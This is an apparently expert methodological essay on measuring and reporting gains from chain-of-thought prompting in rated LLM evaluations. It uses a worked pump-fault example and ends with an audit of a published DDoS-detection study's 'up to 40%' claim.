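Ansari and colleagues found similar problems on a larger scale, so mechanical checks also need to be verified. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 308 apparent model errors on six physics tests. They traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grading mistake, and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

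For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by the model. This was a sensible use of their time, but such a review cannot find wrong answers that the grader accepted. When comparing prompts, reviewing the rejections from only one of them could also create a false gain. If graders wrongly reject four right answers under each prompt, and researchers re-examine only the new prompt's rejections, the review adds four right answers to the new prompt's score alone. Researchers should re-examine rejections from both prompts and a random sample of accepted answers.

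A faulty answer key can even reverse a result. Suppose that on 50 tasks the new prompt produces 45 right answers and the old one 40. The key is wrong on five tasks because the expert who wrote it made a common mistake. On those five, the old prompt's answers contain the same mistake, while the new prompt's answers are right. Scored against this key, the old prompt gets 45 and the new one 40.

As models improve, a disagreement between model and rater becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a pump has one of two faults. The model picks the right one 95% of the time and the engineer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 14% of pumps:

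0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14.

The model is right in 68% of these disagreements (0.095 / 0.14). If the engineer marked them all as model errors, the model would appear to be right only 86% of the time.

Random mistakes like these make an accuracy gain look smaller. If the model was right 85% of the time under standard prompting, the same engineer would agree with it 78% of the time, and a true gain of 10 points would look like 8. An engineer who was right only 70% of the time would see a gain of 4 points. Ratings can overstate the gain when mistakes favour one prompt, as when raters who cannot follow an argument give it credit for looking rigorous.

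Raters can still find errors in work they could not have produced, because checking a step is often easier than thinking of it. But they should have to identify the step they reject and explain why it is false. A second expert can then examine that step using both the model's derivation and the first expert's objection. An "uncertain" label, like the one the proof judges had, would also distinguish raters who found no error from those who could not tell.

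The expert's speciality matters more as the tasks get harder. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. Most of a panel of physicists could therefore lack expertise in the problem they are rating. Researchers should match each output to a rater who works on that kind of problem, and report how they made the match.

Some expert judgements do not require calculating better than the model. Chandra and colleagues write that current agents lack physicists' taste in problems and tend to dwell on details people might find uninteresting, though they base this on experience and did not measure it. Similarly, an engineer may be slower than a model at working out why a town's pump is cavitating, but know better whether the town can manage without it until the weekend.

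## Calculating and reporting the gain

Researchers can calculate different percentage gains from the same ratings. If three engineers score outputs for 20 past pump faults on a scale from 1 to 5, and the mean is 3.0 under standard prompting and 3.6 under chain-of-thought prompting, the gain is the 20% worked out earlier. If the rating form had numbered the same five boxes from 0 to 4, the same ticks would have given means of 2.0 and 2.6, a gain of 30%.

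| How the researchers express it | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 20% |
| Scale from 0 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 30% |
| Scale from 0 to 100 | 50 | 65 | 15 points, or 30% |
| Distance from the top mark | 2.0 | 1.4 | 30% of the gap closed |

All four rows are correct. A researcher who would rather report 30% than 20% only has to subtract 1 from every score.

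Percentage gains make sense for quantities with a true zero, where zero means none of the thing. A pump that delivers 60 litres a second delivers 20% more than one that delivers 50, and the figure is still 20% in gallons. The Celsius scale has no true zero. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is a 100% increase in the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 °F to 68 °F, is a 36% increase. Rating scales also lack a true zero, because a 1 for logical structure is the lowest available score and doesn't mean that the report contains no logic.

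Unlike ratings, counts have a true zero, so a percentage change in a count doesn't depend on how the rating scale is numbered. If a model gets 12 of 20 diagnoses right under one prompt and 15 under the other, it gets 25% more right. The percentage still depends on whether the gain is calculated from right or wrong diagnoses, because the wrong ones fall from 8 to 5, or by 37.5%.

### Low baselines and mixed averages

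A low starting score makes any relative gain look larger. The share of the gap closed, which is the absolute gain divided by the distance from the baseline to the top of the scale, does the opposite:

| Change on a 1-to-5 scale | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.1 | 0.6 | 40% | 17% |
| 3.0 to 3.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 30% |
| 4.0 to 4.6 | 0.6 | 15% | 60% |

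The two measures put these results in opposite orders. The 40% in the first row belongs to reports that are still poor.

*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019) uses the measure in the last column, under the name "normalized improvement", on the grounds that 5 points matter more when only 10 are left to gain than when 20 are. But this measure is as sensitive to small changes near the top of a scale as the relative gain is near the bottom. On a five-point scale, a rise from 4.8 to 4.9 closes half the gap, and a slightly more generous rating from one engineer could produce it.

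Averaging percentage gains across criteria gives extra weight to whichever criterion started lowest. If completeness rises from 2 to 3 and technical accuracy stays at 4, the gains are 50% and 0%, which average 25%, but the combined mean rises from 3.0 to 3.5, or 16.7%. When chain-of-thought outputs are compared with bare answers, the criterion that started lowest is usually the one that rewards visible steps.

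Averaging the percentage changes of individual reports can show a gain even when the mean score has not changed. Suppose one report's score rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another's falls from 4 to 2 (−50%). The average of the two percentages is +25%, although the mean score is 3.0 before and after. Researchers should average the scores first and calculate a percentage last, if at all.

### "Up to" figures

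Many studies test several models on several criteria and put the largest gain in the abstract. With enough comparisons, the largest gain will look impressive even if the prompt has no effect. For example, scoring four models on five criteria gives 20 comparisons. If each comparison rests on 20 tasks like those above, chance alone typically moves its gain up or down by about 0.34 points. The largest of 20 independent gains would then average about 0.63 points, which could be accurately reported in the abstract as an improvement of "up to 21%". Scores on different criteria tend to move together, so the expected largest gain would be somewhat smaller.

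The number of comparisons grows quickly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the example of eight models combined with five prompts, where testing every combination against every other takes 780 comparisons. If no combinations really differed, about 39 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Researchers can avoid this by naming one main comparison before they see the scores and reporting all the others beside it. If several comparisons matter equally, they can widen the intervals or adjust the significance tests to account for the number of comparisons. An "up to" figure is harmless next to the full table, but it adds little.

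### How uncertain the gain is

The prompt in the running example does not help equally with every fault. Some reports gain 2 points and others lose 1 or 2, so the differences between the two prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 20 faults, the standard error, which measures how far the average gain would typically stray by chance, is

1.5 / √20 = 0.34 points.

For a sample of this size, a 95% interval extends about 2.09 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

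0.6 ± 2.09 × 0.34, or about −0.1 to 1.3 points.

Dividing that range by the baseline of 3.0 gives −3% to 43%. The data are compatible with a prompt that does very slight harm or one that produces a large improvement. This percentage range is a little too narrow because it treats the baseline as exactly known.

Some papers also express the gain in standard deviations, as the reviews of medical trials did. Readers then need to know which standard deviation the researchers used. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the differences gives 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If the scores under each prompt have a standard deviation of 1.2, dividing by that instead gives 0.5.

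The interval above comes from a paired analysis, in which the researchers subtract the two scores for each fault and then work with the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this over comparing two overall averages, because it removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. How much it helps depends on how closely the scores under the two prompts follow each other:

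| Design, with a gain of 0.6 points | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Different faults for each prompt, 20 each | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Same 20 faults, weakly related scores (correlation 0.2) | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| Same 20 faults, closely related scores (correlation 0.7) | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The correlation in the example is weak, so pairing helps little. Generating several reports per fault would help more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on a test of 164 questions, a paired comparison has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and that averaging repeated answers can cut this to 1 or 2 points.

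The formula used here is rough for small sets of ratings. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the usual large-sample theory for fewer than a few hundred data points. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals, a popular alternative based on resampling the data, were nearly always too narrow. For differences between ratings, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval. The software that accompanies the paper does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, a minimum that many rating studies don't meet.

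### Tasks and raters

Three engineers scoring 20 pairs of reports produce 60 differences, but these cover only 20 faults, so they are not 60 independent observations. If the engineers agreed perfectly, entering all 60 into the formula would reduce the standard error from 0.34 to 0.19 and narrow the interval to 0.2 to 1.0, which excludes zero. Yet the second and third engineers would have added no information about how the prompt handles other faults.

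Similar mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so correct confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

The simplest remedy is to average the engineers' scores for each report before doing anything else. A mixed model, like the one described earlier with terms for raters and tasks, is more flexible. If it lets the prompt's effect vary between both, the uncertainty in the average gain has two main parts:

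(standard error)² = (variance of the gain across tasks) / (number of tasks) + (variance of the gain across raters) / (number of raters).

If the engineers' personal gains for the prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the calculation is 1.5² / 20 + 0.4² / 3 = 0.166, and the standard error is 0.41. With 2,000 faults instead of 20, the standard error would still be 0.23, because the second term shrinks only when the researchers add engineers.

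In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the smallest difference a benchmark could reliably detect with a single language model as judge ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points. Judges disagreed much less about which system was better when they chose between two answers than when they scored each one. Human experts may vary more or less than these judges, but the same algebra applies.

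Whether to count both parts depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. The estimate of the second is less certain, so two models can differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider set. In the pump example, the interval is narrower for the claim "these three engineers preferred the new reports on these 20 faults" than for "engineers prefer the new reports", but most readers will take the first claim to mean the second.

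Some researchers have experts rate a small set of outputs and a language model score the rest. They check that the model's scores agree well with the experts' and run their statistical tests on the model's scores. Arawjo found that this produces false positives, and that for some common agreement measures the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a small, consistent bias toward one prompt barely lowers agreement but looks like a significant gain when the model scores consistently.

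Prediction-powered inference corrects for this by using the experts' scores to estimate the judge's bias. For example, the judge's scores might show a gain of 0.5 points across 500 pairs of reports. On 50 of those pairs, chosen at random, the judge's scores show a gain of 0.6 and the engineers' scores show a gain of 0.3. The judge's scores overstate the gain by 0.3 on those 50 pairs, so the basic corrected estimate for the full set is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points. The interval around this estimate has to allow for the uncertainty in the correction, which is based on only 50 pairs.

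### Ratings as ordered labels

All these calculations treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the engineers' ratings only mean that a 5 is better than a 4. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2019 review in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and one gave a reason for it. Averaging such ratings can even rank the system people prefer below the other one.

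Suppose ten standard reports on the pump all get a 3, meaning "usable after corrections". Of ten chain-of-thought reports, seven get a 4 and three get a 1, meaning "would damage the pump". The mean rating rises from 3.0 to 3.1. But if a manager assigns a value of 0 to a report rated 1, 6 to a report rated 3 and 7 to a report rated 4, the average value falls from 6.0 for the standard reports to 4.9 for the chain-of-thought reports. The manager would therefore choose the standard reports, even though these values follow the same order as the ratings.

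An ordinal model avoids the assumption by estimating how the prompt changes the odds of reaching each level. If 30% of standard reports score 4 or higher, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. A new prompt that triples those odds would raise them to 1.29, so 1.29 / 2.29 = 56% of reports would reach that level. The same tripling would raise the share scoring 3 or higher from 70% to 88%.

The usual version of the model assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every level. The manager's case would break this assumption, since the prompt produced more 4s and more 1s. Researchers can check the assumption by listing how many reports got each score. This takes only five numbers per prompt and would improve many papers.

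*Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk on the statistics of such studies, argues that established regression models of this kind already handle most of the problem. It calls the large-sample formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, adds that treating ordered labels as measurements makes small studies even less likely to detect a real difference. Means are easier to understand and usually give a difference in the same direction as the ordinal model. When the two disagree, readers can see why in the counts.

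### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study that reaches significance tends to overstate the gain, even if the researchers are honest. Suppose the true gain is 0.3 points, or 10%, and many teams each test 20 faults with the same spread as before. To reach significance, a team's estimate has to be at least 0.70 points. Only about 12% of the teams will get an estimate that high, and their average will be about 0.87 points, or 29%. If journals publish only those results, readers will see a gain nearly three times its real size.

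With 200 faults, an estimate of 0.21 points would be enough to reach significance. About 80% of the teams would reach it, and their estimates would average 0.34.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) collected 117 comparisons between new language systems and their best baselines, from 41 papers that used human rating scales. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer. The reported gains varied widely, with a standard deviation equal to about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between systems, but small samples would also produce it.

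Given the spread in the example, a team that expects a gain of 0.6 points needs about 52 faults for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a team that expects 0.3 needs about 200. The team should base the expected gain on what would matter to a waterworks, because a figure from an earlier small study is probably inflated.

### A cautious report of a higher score

*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for summarising a medical text. The text was a two-part expert consensus on rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus, a cushion of cartilage in the knee. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each summarised both parts in at most 300 words, once from a single instruction and once from a longer prompt with explicit reasoning steps. Three physiotherapists also wrote summaries. Three other physiotherapists,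 who did not know who or what had written each summary, scored them all from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the researchers took the median of their scores.

Across the 30 comparisons between the two prompts, the multi-step prompt had the higher median in eight, the lower in five and the same in 17, often because both medians were already at 5. All five lower medians were Claude's. In four of the eight comparisons where the multi-step prompt did better, the median for ChatGPT or Gemini rose from 3 to 5 for quality of information or for trust and confidence.

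Lindskog and colleagues wrote that the advantages of chain-of-thought prompting were "primarily numerical rather than statistically significant". They could have claimed that it improved quality "by up to 67%", because a rise from 3 to 5 is a relative gain of 67%. They call the study exploratory and warn that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the prompts are equivalent. They also print every median with its lowest and highest score, which shows that at least one physiotherapist still gave ChatGPT's improved summary a 3.

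The warning is even more necessary than they suggest. Their p-values are consistent with tests that compare the scores of just three raters. With three raters and three conditions, the usual approximation for the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.0498, even if all the raters agree perfectly. They reported 0.0498 for Claude and for Gemini on one outcome, the rejection of misleading questions, where all three raters preferred both prompts to the human experts. The lowest possible p-value for a comparison of two conditions is 0.083, so no difference between the prompts, however large, could have reached 0.05.

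Lindskog and colleagues acknowledge that they had few summaries and were unsure what to count as an independent observation. The data do not support their suggestion that the benefit may depend on the model. The longer prompt also assigned the model an expert role and asked for bullet points, so a clear gain would not have shown that the reasoning steps caused it. Their wording is still a good example for other small studies because it describes which way the scores leaned without presenting this as a finding.

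To claim that two prompts are equally good, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such bounds in advance. The pump study's interval of −0.1 to 1.3 would show neither equivalence nor a gain, so 20 faults were too few.

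### What relative figures do to readers

Relative figures are useful because they are short, make sense to someone who has never seen the rating form, and can put results from different measures on a common scale. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), on methods that show which parts of an image a model relied on, averages results from two tests. Scores usually fall between 0.6 and 0.8 on one test and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the other. The paper averages relative differences because an average of the absolute differences would mostly reflect the first test.

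One better way to report a gain on a rating scale is to divide it by the scale's range. A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4 points, so a gain of 0.6 points is 15% of the range. This percentage stays the same if the options are renumbered, for example from 0 to 4.

Health researchers have studied how relative figures affect readers. Lowering the risk of an illness from 10% to 5% is a 50% relative reduction, and so is lowering it from 2% to 1%. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, which describes a course on the difference between relative and absolute reductions, notes that both lay people and health professionals find the relative ones larger and more convincing.

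The format can also change decisions. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial about statins, cites systematic reviews in which people were more likely to choose a treatment when they saw its relative effect. People judged the benefit more accurately when they saw the percentage affected with and without treatment.

These studies concern the risk of illness, and a manager choosing a prompt may react differently. But a percentage gain in ratings is even easier to misread, because a score of 3.0, unlike a 2% risk, has no meaning outside the study. For ratings, the equivalent of the clearer format is to print both means and the ends of the scale. "From 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5" is hardly longer than "20% better", and a reader can work out the percentage from it.

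### What the guidelines ask for

CHART is the most relevant reporting guideline. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe how 531 people rated candidate items before a panel of 48 settled on a checklist of 12 items with 39 parts. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of guidelines for health research, lists six journals that published the guideline simultaneously.

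In a rating study, researchers should publish their prompts and all the chatbot's responses. They should also state how they chose the sample size, which statistical methods and measures they used, how many people evaluated the responses, who those people were, and whether they were blinded to the chatbot's identity.

The checklist doesn't cover reporting absolute gains alongside relative ones, or stating the ends of the rating scale. It also omits confidence intervals, although CHART's fuller guidance calls for them. It covers blinding to the chatbot, but a comparison of prompts needs blinding to the prompt. A paper could therefore satisfy every item and still report its gain only as "up to 40%". Huo and colleagues note that CHART is a guide to reporting and not a tool for judging quality.

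Outside health, the newest guidance covers automated tests. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which includes a part on analysing and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises checking automatic scores against human judgements, but does not cover assessments that need experts or how to interpret results. Neither document gives much guidance on how to report a gain in expert ratings.

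Reporting is often incomplete even where guidance exists. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and 46% to 67% reported uncertainty of any kind, depending on who coded the papers.

### A results table

The main table for the pump study could look like this. The engineers scored each criterion from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose the overall mean as the main result before they saw any scores.

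| Outcome (20 faults, three engineers) | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall mean** | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) |
| Logical structure | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Completeness | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.7 (−0.1 to 1.5) |
| Technical accuracy | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) |
| Correct diagnoses | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 percentage points (−19 to 28) |

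A note under the table should list each engineer's gain (here 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points) and state that the intervals apply to these three engineers. It should also state that three diagnoses changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The number of reports at each score can go in an appendix.

The same data would have allowed the headline "chain-of-thought prompting improves reasoning by up to 36%", from the rise in logical structure. The abstract could say this instead:

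"Three blinded engineers scored reports on 20 past pump faults from 1 to 5. The mean score was 3.6 with chain-of-thought prompting and 3.0 with standard prompting, a difference of 0.6 points (95% interval −0.1 to 1.3). The chain-of-thought reports scored higher mainly on logical structure, but the study was too small to establish an overall gain. The model diagnosed about as many faults correctly with chain-of-thought prompting (13) as with standard prompting (12)."

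## Auditing a published claim of 40% better reasoning

Zhou and colleagues made a bolder claim in their April 2026 study of network attacks. According to their abstract, structured prompts improved reasoning by "up to 40% in smaller models", and strong agreement between the human raters confirmed the result. Readers can check much of this with the paper's tables and some arithmetic.

### The study

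The models had to recognise distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a network with traffic to block legitimate users. Zhou and colleagues took 400 records from a public dataset, each with 23 columns, including the correct label, attack or normal traffic. The models classified the traffic and explained their answers.

The results cover 11 models, from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to ChatGPT-5.1. Each model received four prompts. The researchers wrote one unstructured and one structured prompt, and ChatGPT wrote another of each. The structured prompts combined 16 instructions, such as to act as a security analyst, cite evidence for each inference and reason step by step.

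Two researchers scored the explanations, and the paper gives their average scores on four criteria. The team also compared the models' verdicts with the labels, so the study has a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the raters.

### The baseline

The experiment compares structured with unstructured prompts, which is not the same as comparing chain-of-thought with standard prompting. Its description doesn't give the wording of the unstructured prompts, so readers can't tell whether those prompts asked for reasons. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from comparing explanations with bare verdicts.

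Using two authors for the prompts was a good idea, and it allows a useful check. These are the mean faithfulness scores for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Who wrote the prompt | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| ChatGPT | 1.58 | 1.70 |

The plain prompt written by ChatGPT did slightly better than the researchers' structured one, and the same is true for the four other largest models in the tables. For these models, having ChatGPT write the plain prompt raised faithfulness more than adding structure to the researchers' prompt did, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that the structure drives the gains rather than the wording. A team that used ChatGPT's plain prompt as its baseline and then tested the researchers' structured prompt would have reported a small loss.

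### Criteria that match the instructions

The structured prompts have a serious case of prompt-criterion overlap, because every tabulated criterion rewards something that they order:

| Criterion | What the raters rewarded | What the structured prompt ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Reasoning tied to features in the data | Cite evidence and tie each inference to a feature |
| Faithfulness | No unsupported assumptions | Avoid unstated assumptions and stay within the data |
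| Structure compliance | The pattern observation, evidence, conclusion | Use the pattern observation, evidence, conclusion |
| Taxonomy alignment | Agreement with known types of DDoS attack | Relate the reasoning to known types of attack |

The overlap matters most for structure, where a higher score may mean only that the model followed the layout. It matters less for faithfulness, because an explanation with fewer invented facts is better even if the model was instructed not to invent them.

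Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of instructions to see which scores fell. Removing the instructions on layout and step-by-step reasoning mainly lowered the structure score, while removing those on evidence lowered the evidence and faithfulness scores most. They treat this as a sign that the instructions work, but overlap between the instructions and the rating criteria would produce the same pattern.

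Among the larger models, structure generally gained no more than the other criteria, though it should have gained more if the layout alone had impressed the raters. With the hand-written prompts, GPT-OSS 20B gained exactly 0.14 points on all four criteria. Either the prompts improved four different qualities equally, or the raters' general impression of an output affected all their scores.

The definitions also have gaps. The evidence criterion gives "entropy measures" as an example of a feature that a model might cite. The dataset appears to be *DDOS attack SDN Dataset* (Ahuja, Singal and Mukhopadhyay, 2020), which was created by simulating a network. Its listed features include packet counts, byte counts and transfer rates, but not entropy. Entropy here would describe how evenly traffic is spread, for example across addresses, which can't be calculated from a single record. A model that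 cited an entropy value for one record would have invented it, yet a rater following the definition might give it credit for evidence.

The labels also record only whether traffic was malicious, not the type of attack, so the raters had no reference answers for taxonomy. The definition also doesn't explain how to score normal traffic, which belongs to no attack category. Zhou and colleagues describe a fifth criterion, confidence calibration, but report neither scores nor agreement for it.

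### The raters

The two researchers who scored the outputs also helped generate the prompts, so they had good reason to expect the structured prompts to score higher. The paper describes no blinding, and even with blinding, the observation-evidence-conclusion layout would have identified many structured outputs. Unblinded assessors in medical trials have tended to exaggerate the benefit of new treatments, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance.

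Zhou and colleagues call their two raters independent and present using two as a way to reduce bias, but a second rater does not remove a preference that both share. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) is more cautious in a similar situation. Its author scored 50 cases blind and agreed well with an automated judge (kappa 0.786), but acknowledges that having designed the scoring rubric may have introduced bias.

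Cohen's kappa between Zhou and colleagues' raters was 0.87 for evidence, 0.84 for faithfulness, 0.89 for structure and 0.82 for taxonomy. These values are high, but Zhou and colleagues apparently calculated them across all the outputs together, so part of the agreement may come from both raters favouring the same prompts. They overstate the result when they write that the values show the improvements do not depend on subjective interpretation.

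It is also unclear how many outputs the raters read. Running eleven models with four prompts on 400 records would produce 17,600 outputs. At one minute per output, each rater would need 293 hours to read them all, not counting the extra tests.

The printed averages give a clue to the sample size. *The GRIM test* (Brown, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported mean is possible for a given sample size. For example, the average of 50 whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.02, so its second decimal is always even. The audited paper gives 64 mean ratings for Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 70B and ChatGPT, and 63 of them end in an even digit. If the raters had scored hundreds of outputs per prompt, about half of the means should end in an odd digit.

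The pattern would fit two raters scoring 25 outputs under each prompt, except for the single value of 1.55. Some unusual form of rounding could also produce it. Among the same 64 means, the mean for evidence is exactly 0.02 higher than the mean for faithfulness in 15 of 16 cases. This is harder to explain, because separate ratings of two qualities would rarely stay so close. The raters' individual scores would show how this happened, and without them it would be unwise to rely much on small differences in the table.

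Sample size affects whether a gain can be distinguished from zero. Suppose the raters scored 25 pairs of outputs for each comparison, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.25 points on either side of each gain, so a gain of 0.32 would be distinguishable from zero, but a gain of 0.10 would not. Zhou and colleagues call the improvements significant but report no intervals or significance tests.

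### Recalculating the gain

The largest relative gain in faithfulness belongs to the smallest model, and the smallest belongs to ChatGPT with the prompts that ChatGPT wrote:

| | Gemma 2B, hand-written prompts | ChatGPT-5.1, ChatGPT's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured prompt | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Structured prompt | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| Absolute gain | 0.32 points | 0.10 points |
| Relative gain | 45.7% | 5.9% |
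| Share of the gap closed, if the top score is 2 | 25% | 33% |
| Share of the gap closed, if the top score is 5 | 7% | 3% |

The paper doesn't state the ends of the scale. The bottom must be below 1, since one average is 0.70. The top is probably 2, because the best averages are just under 1.9 and Zhou and colleagues describe those models as performing very well. If so, ChatGPT closed a larger share of its gap to the top score than Gemma did, which reverses the order of the two results. If the top is 5, Gemma comes first on every measure.

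The scale's unusually low numbers also make the percentage gains larger. If the researchers had labelled the same three levels 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, Gemma's means would have been 1.70 and 2.02, a gain of 19%.

The "up to 40%" in the abstract is probably an average over several criteria, because the paper reports a larger figure elsewhere. But it is still a result for the models with the lowest starting scores. The table compares 11 models under two pairs of prompts on four criteria, giving 88 gains, and the paper doesn't identify any of them as the main result.

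### Accuracy rose much less

Zhou and colleagues contrast gains of more than 35% to 40% in the small models' reasoning with accuracy gains of less than 5%, and conclude that structured prompts mainly improve explanations. The contrast is real, but it looks larger than it is because the percentages are on such different scales.

With ChatGPT's own prompts, ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.3%, a relative gain of only 1% but a 12% reduction in errors. Its faithfulness score rose by 5.9%, which closed 33% of the gap to the maximum score, assuming that maximum is 2. Faithfulness improved about six times as much as accuracy in relative gain, and about three times as much in the share of the remaining gap closed.

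The 0.9-point rise in accuracy amounts to about four of the 400 records. If ten verdicts changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly −1 to 3 points. Accuracy rose in every model, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall rise, but the models all classified the same records, so their results are not independent.

On 400 records, accuracy can only move in steps of 0.25 points, but Llama 70B's 90.9% with the hand-written structured prompt falls between those steps, as do at least eight other results. Averaging several runs or leaving out replies that gave no clear verdict would explain this, but Zhou and colleagues mention neither. Their description of the models also lists Gemma models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while the tables list Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion.

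### Do small models benefit most?

Measured in points, the gain in faithfulness with the hand-written prompts falls from 0.32 for Gemma 2B to 0.26 for Gemma 12B, 0.14 for Llama 70B and 0.12 for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT already scored 1.70 with its own unstructured prompt. If the scale's maximum is 2, ChatGPT could have gained at most 0.30 points, less than Gemma 2B's 0.32, however good its new explanations were.

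The claim that small models benefit most depends on how the gain is measured. Their advantage disappears when the gain is measured as the share of the gap to the top score of 2 that each model closed. Under the hand-written prompts, all 11 models closed between 21% and 27% of that gap, and Gemma 2B and ChatGPT both closed 25%.

The labels provide better evidence that small models may well need more guidance on this task. Gemma 2B caught 65% of the attacks with the unstructured hand-written prompt and 73% with the structured one, whereas ChatGPT went from 89% to 91%. The raters had no influence on these figures. Still, the small models' overall accuracy rose by less than 5%.

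Other studies suggest that the pattern is not general. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), models assigned security threats to standard categories. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually helped, but for some smaller models it did not help and caused false positives or invalid outputs. Using a model's own chat format improved how well it followed instructions more than how well it classified threats, a contrast similar to the one Zhou and colleagues found. *Rethinking On-Device LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on DDoS detection and reports that analogies with examples worked better than abstract reasoning. Giving a small model 16 abstract rules may therefore not be the best way to help it.

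### A fair headline

Zhou and colleagues made this audit possible by printing both means for each comparison, whereas many papers give only the percentage. They also report agreement by criterion, measure accuracy separately, and state that accuracy rose far less than the ratings.

The paper's data support the claim that structured prompts raised the explanations' scores on qualities the prompts had asked for, as rated by two members of the research team. There is also some evidence that the prompts helped the models, especially the small ones, classify traffic. The data do not show that reasoning improved by 40%. They also do not support the paper's suggestion that the outputs "surpass the cognitive approaches employed by security analysts", because no analysts explained the same records for comparison.

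A fairer version of the headline would be:

Two researchers who had helped generate the prompts rated explanations from structured prompts higher than those from unstructured prompts. With hand-written prompts, mean faithfulness rose from 0.70 to 1.02 for the smallest model and from 1.52 to 1.64 for ChatGPT. The structured prompts asked for the qualities the researchers rated. Accuracy rose by about 1% to 5%.

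The authors would need to add the ends of the scale and the number of outputs rated.

### The smallest useful rerun

The easiest next step needs no raters. If the team kept the outputs, a program could compare every number in all 17,600 explanations with the record given to the model. This would catch invented packet rates and entropy values but miss false inferences from correct numbers, so some ratings are still necessary.

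One model is enough to test whether the reasoning improved, and Gemma 2B is the natural choice because the claim is strongest for that model. Both prompts, which ChatGPT can write, should give the model the same role and description of the data and ask for reasons in the observation-evidence-conclusion layout. Only the structured prompt should add the remaining instructions, such as to avoid assumptions beyond the data, so that any gain would have to come from those instructions.

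If the differences between paired outputs again have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about 70 records would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. Using 80 records, half of them attacks, leaves a small margin and produces 160 outputs. A pilot should check the standard deviation first.

Four security analysts from outside the team would score the outputs without knowing the prompt. For each record, two would read the structured output and two the unstructured one, and the pairs would change from record to record. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) uses a similar plan, in which two of four blinded raters scored each consultation and every rater received a balanced mix. At three minutes per output, each analyst would need about four hours.

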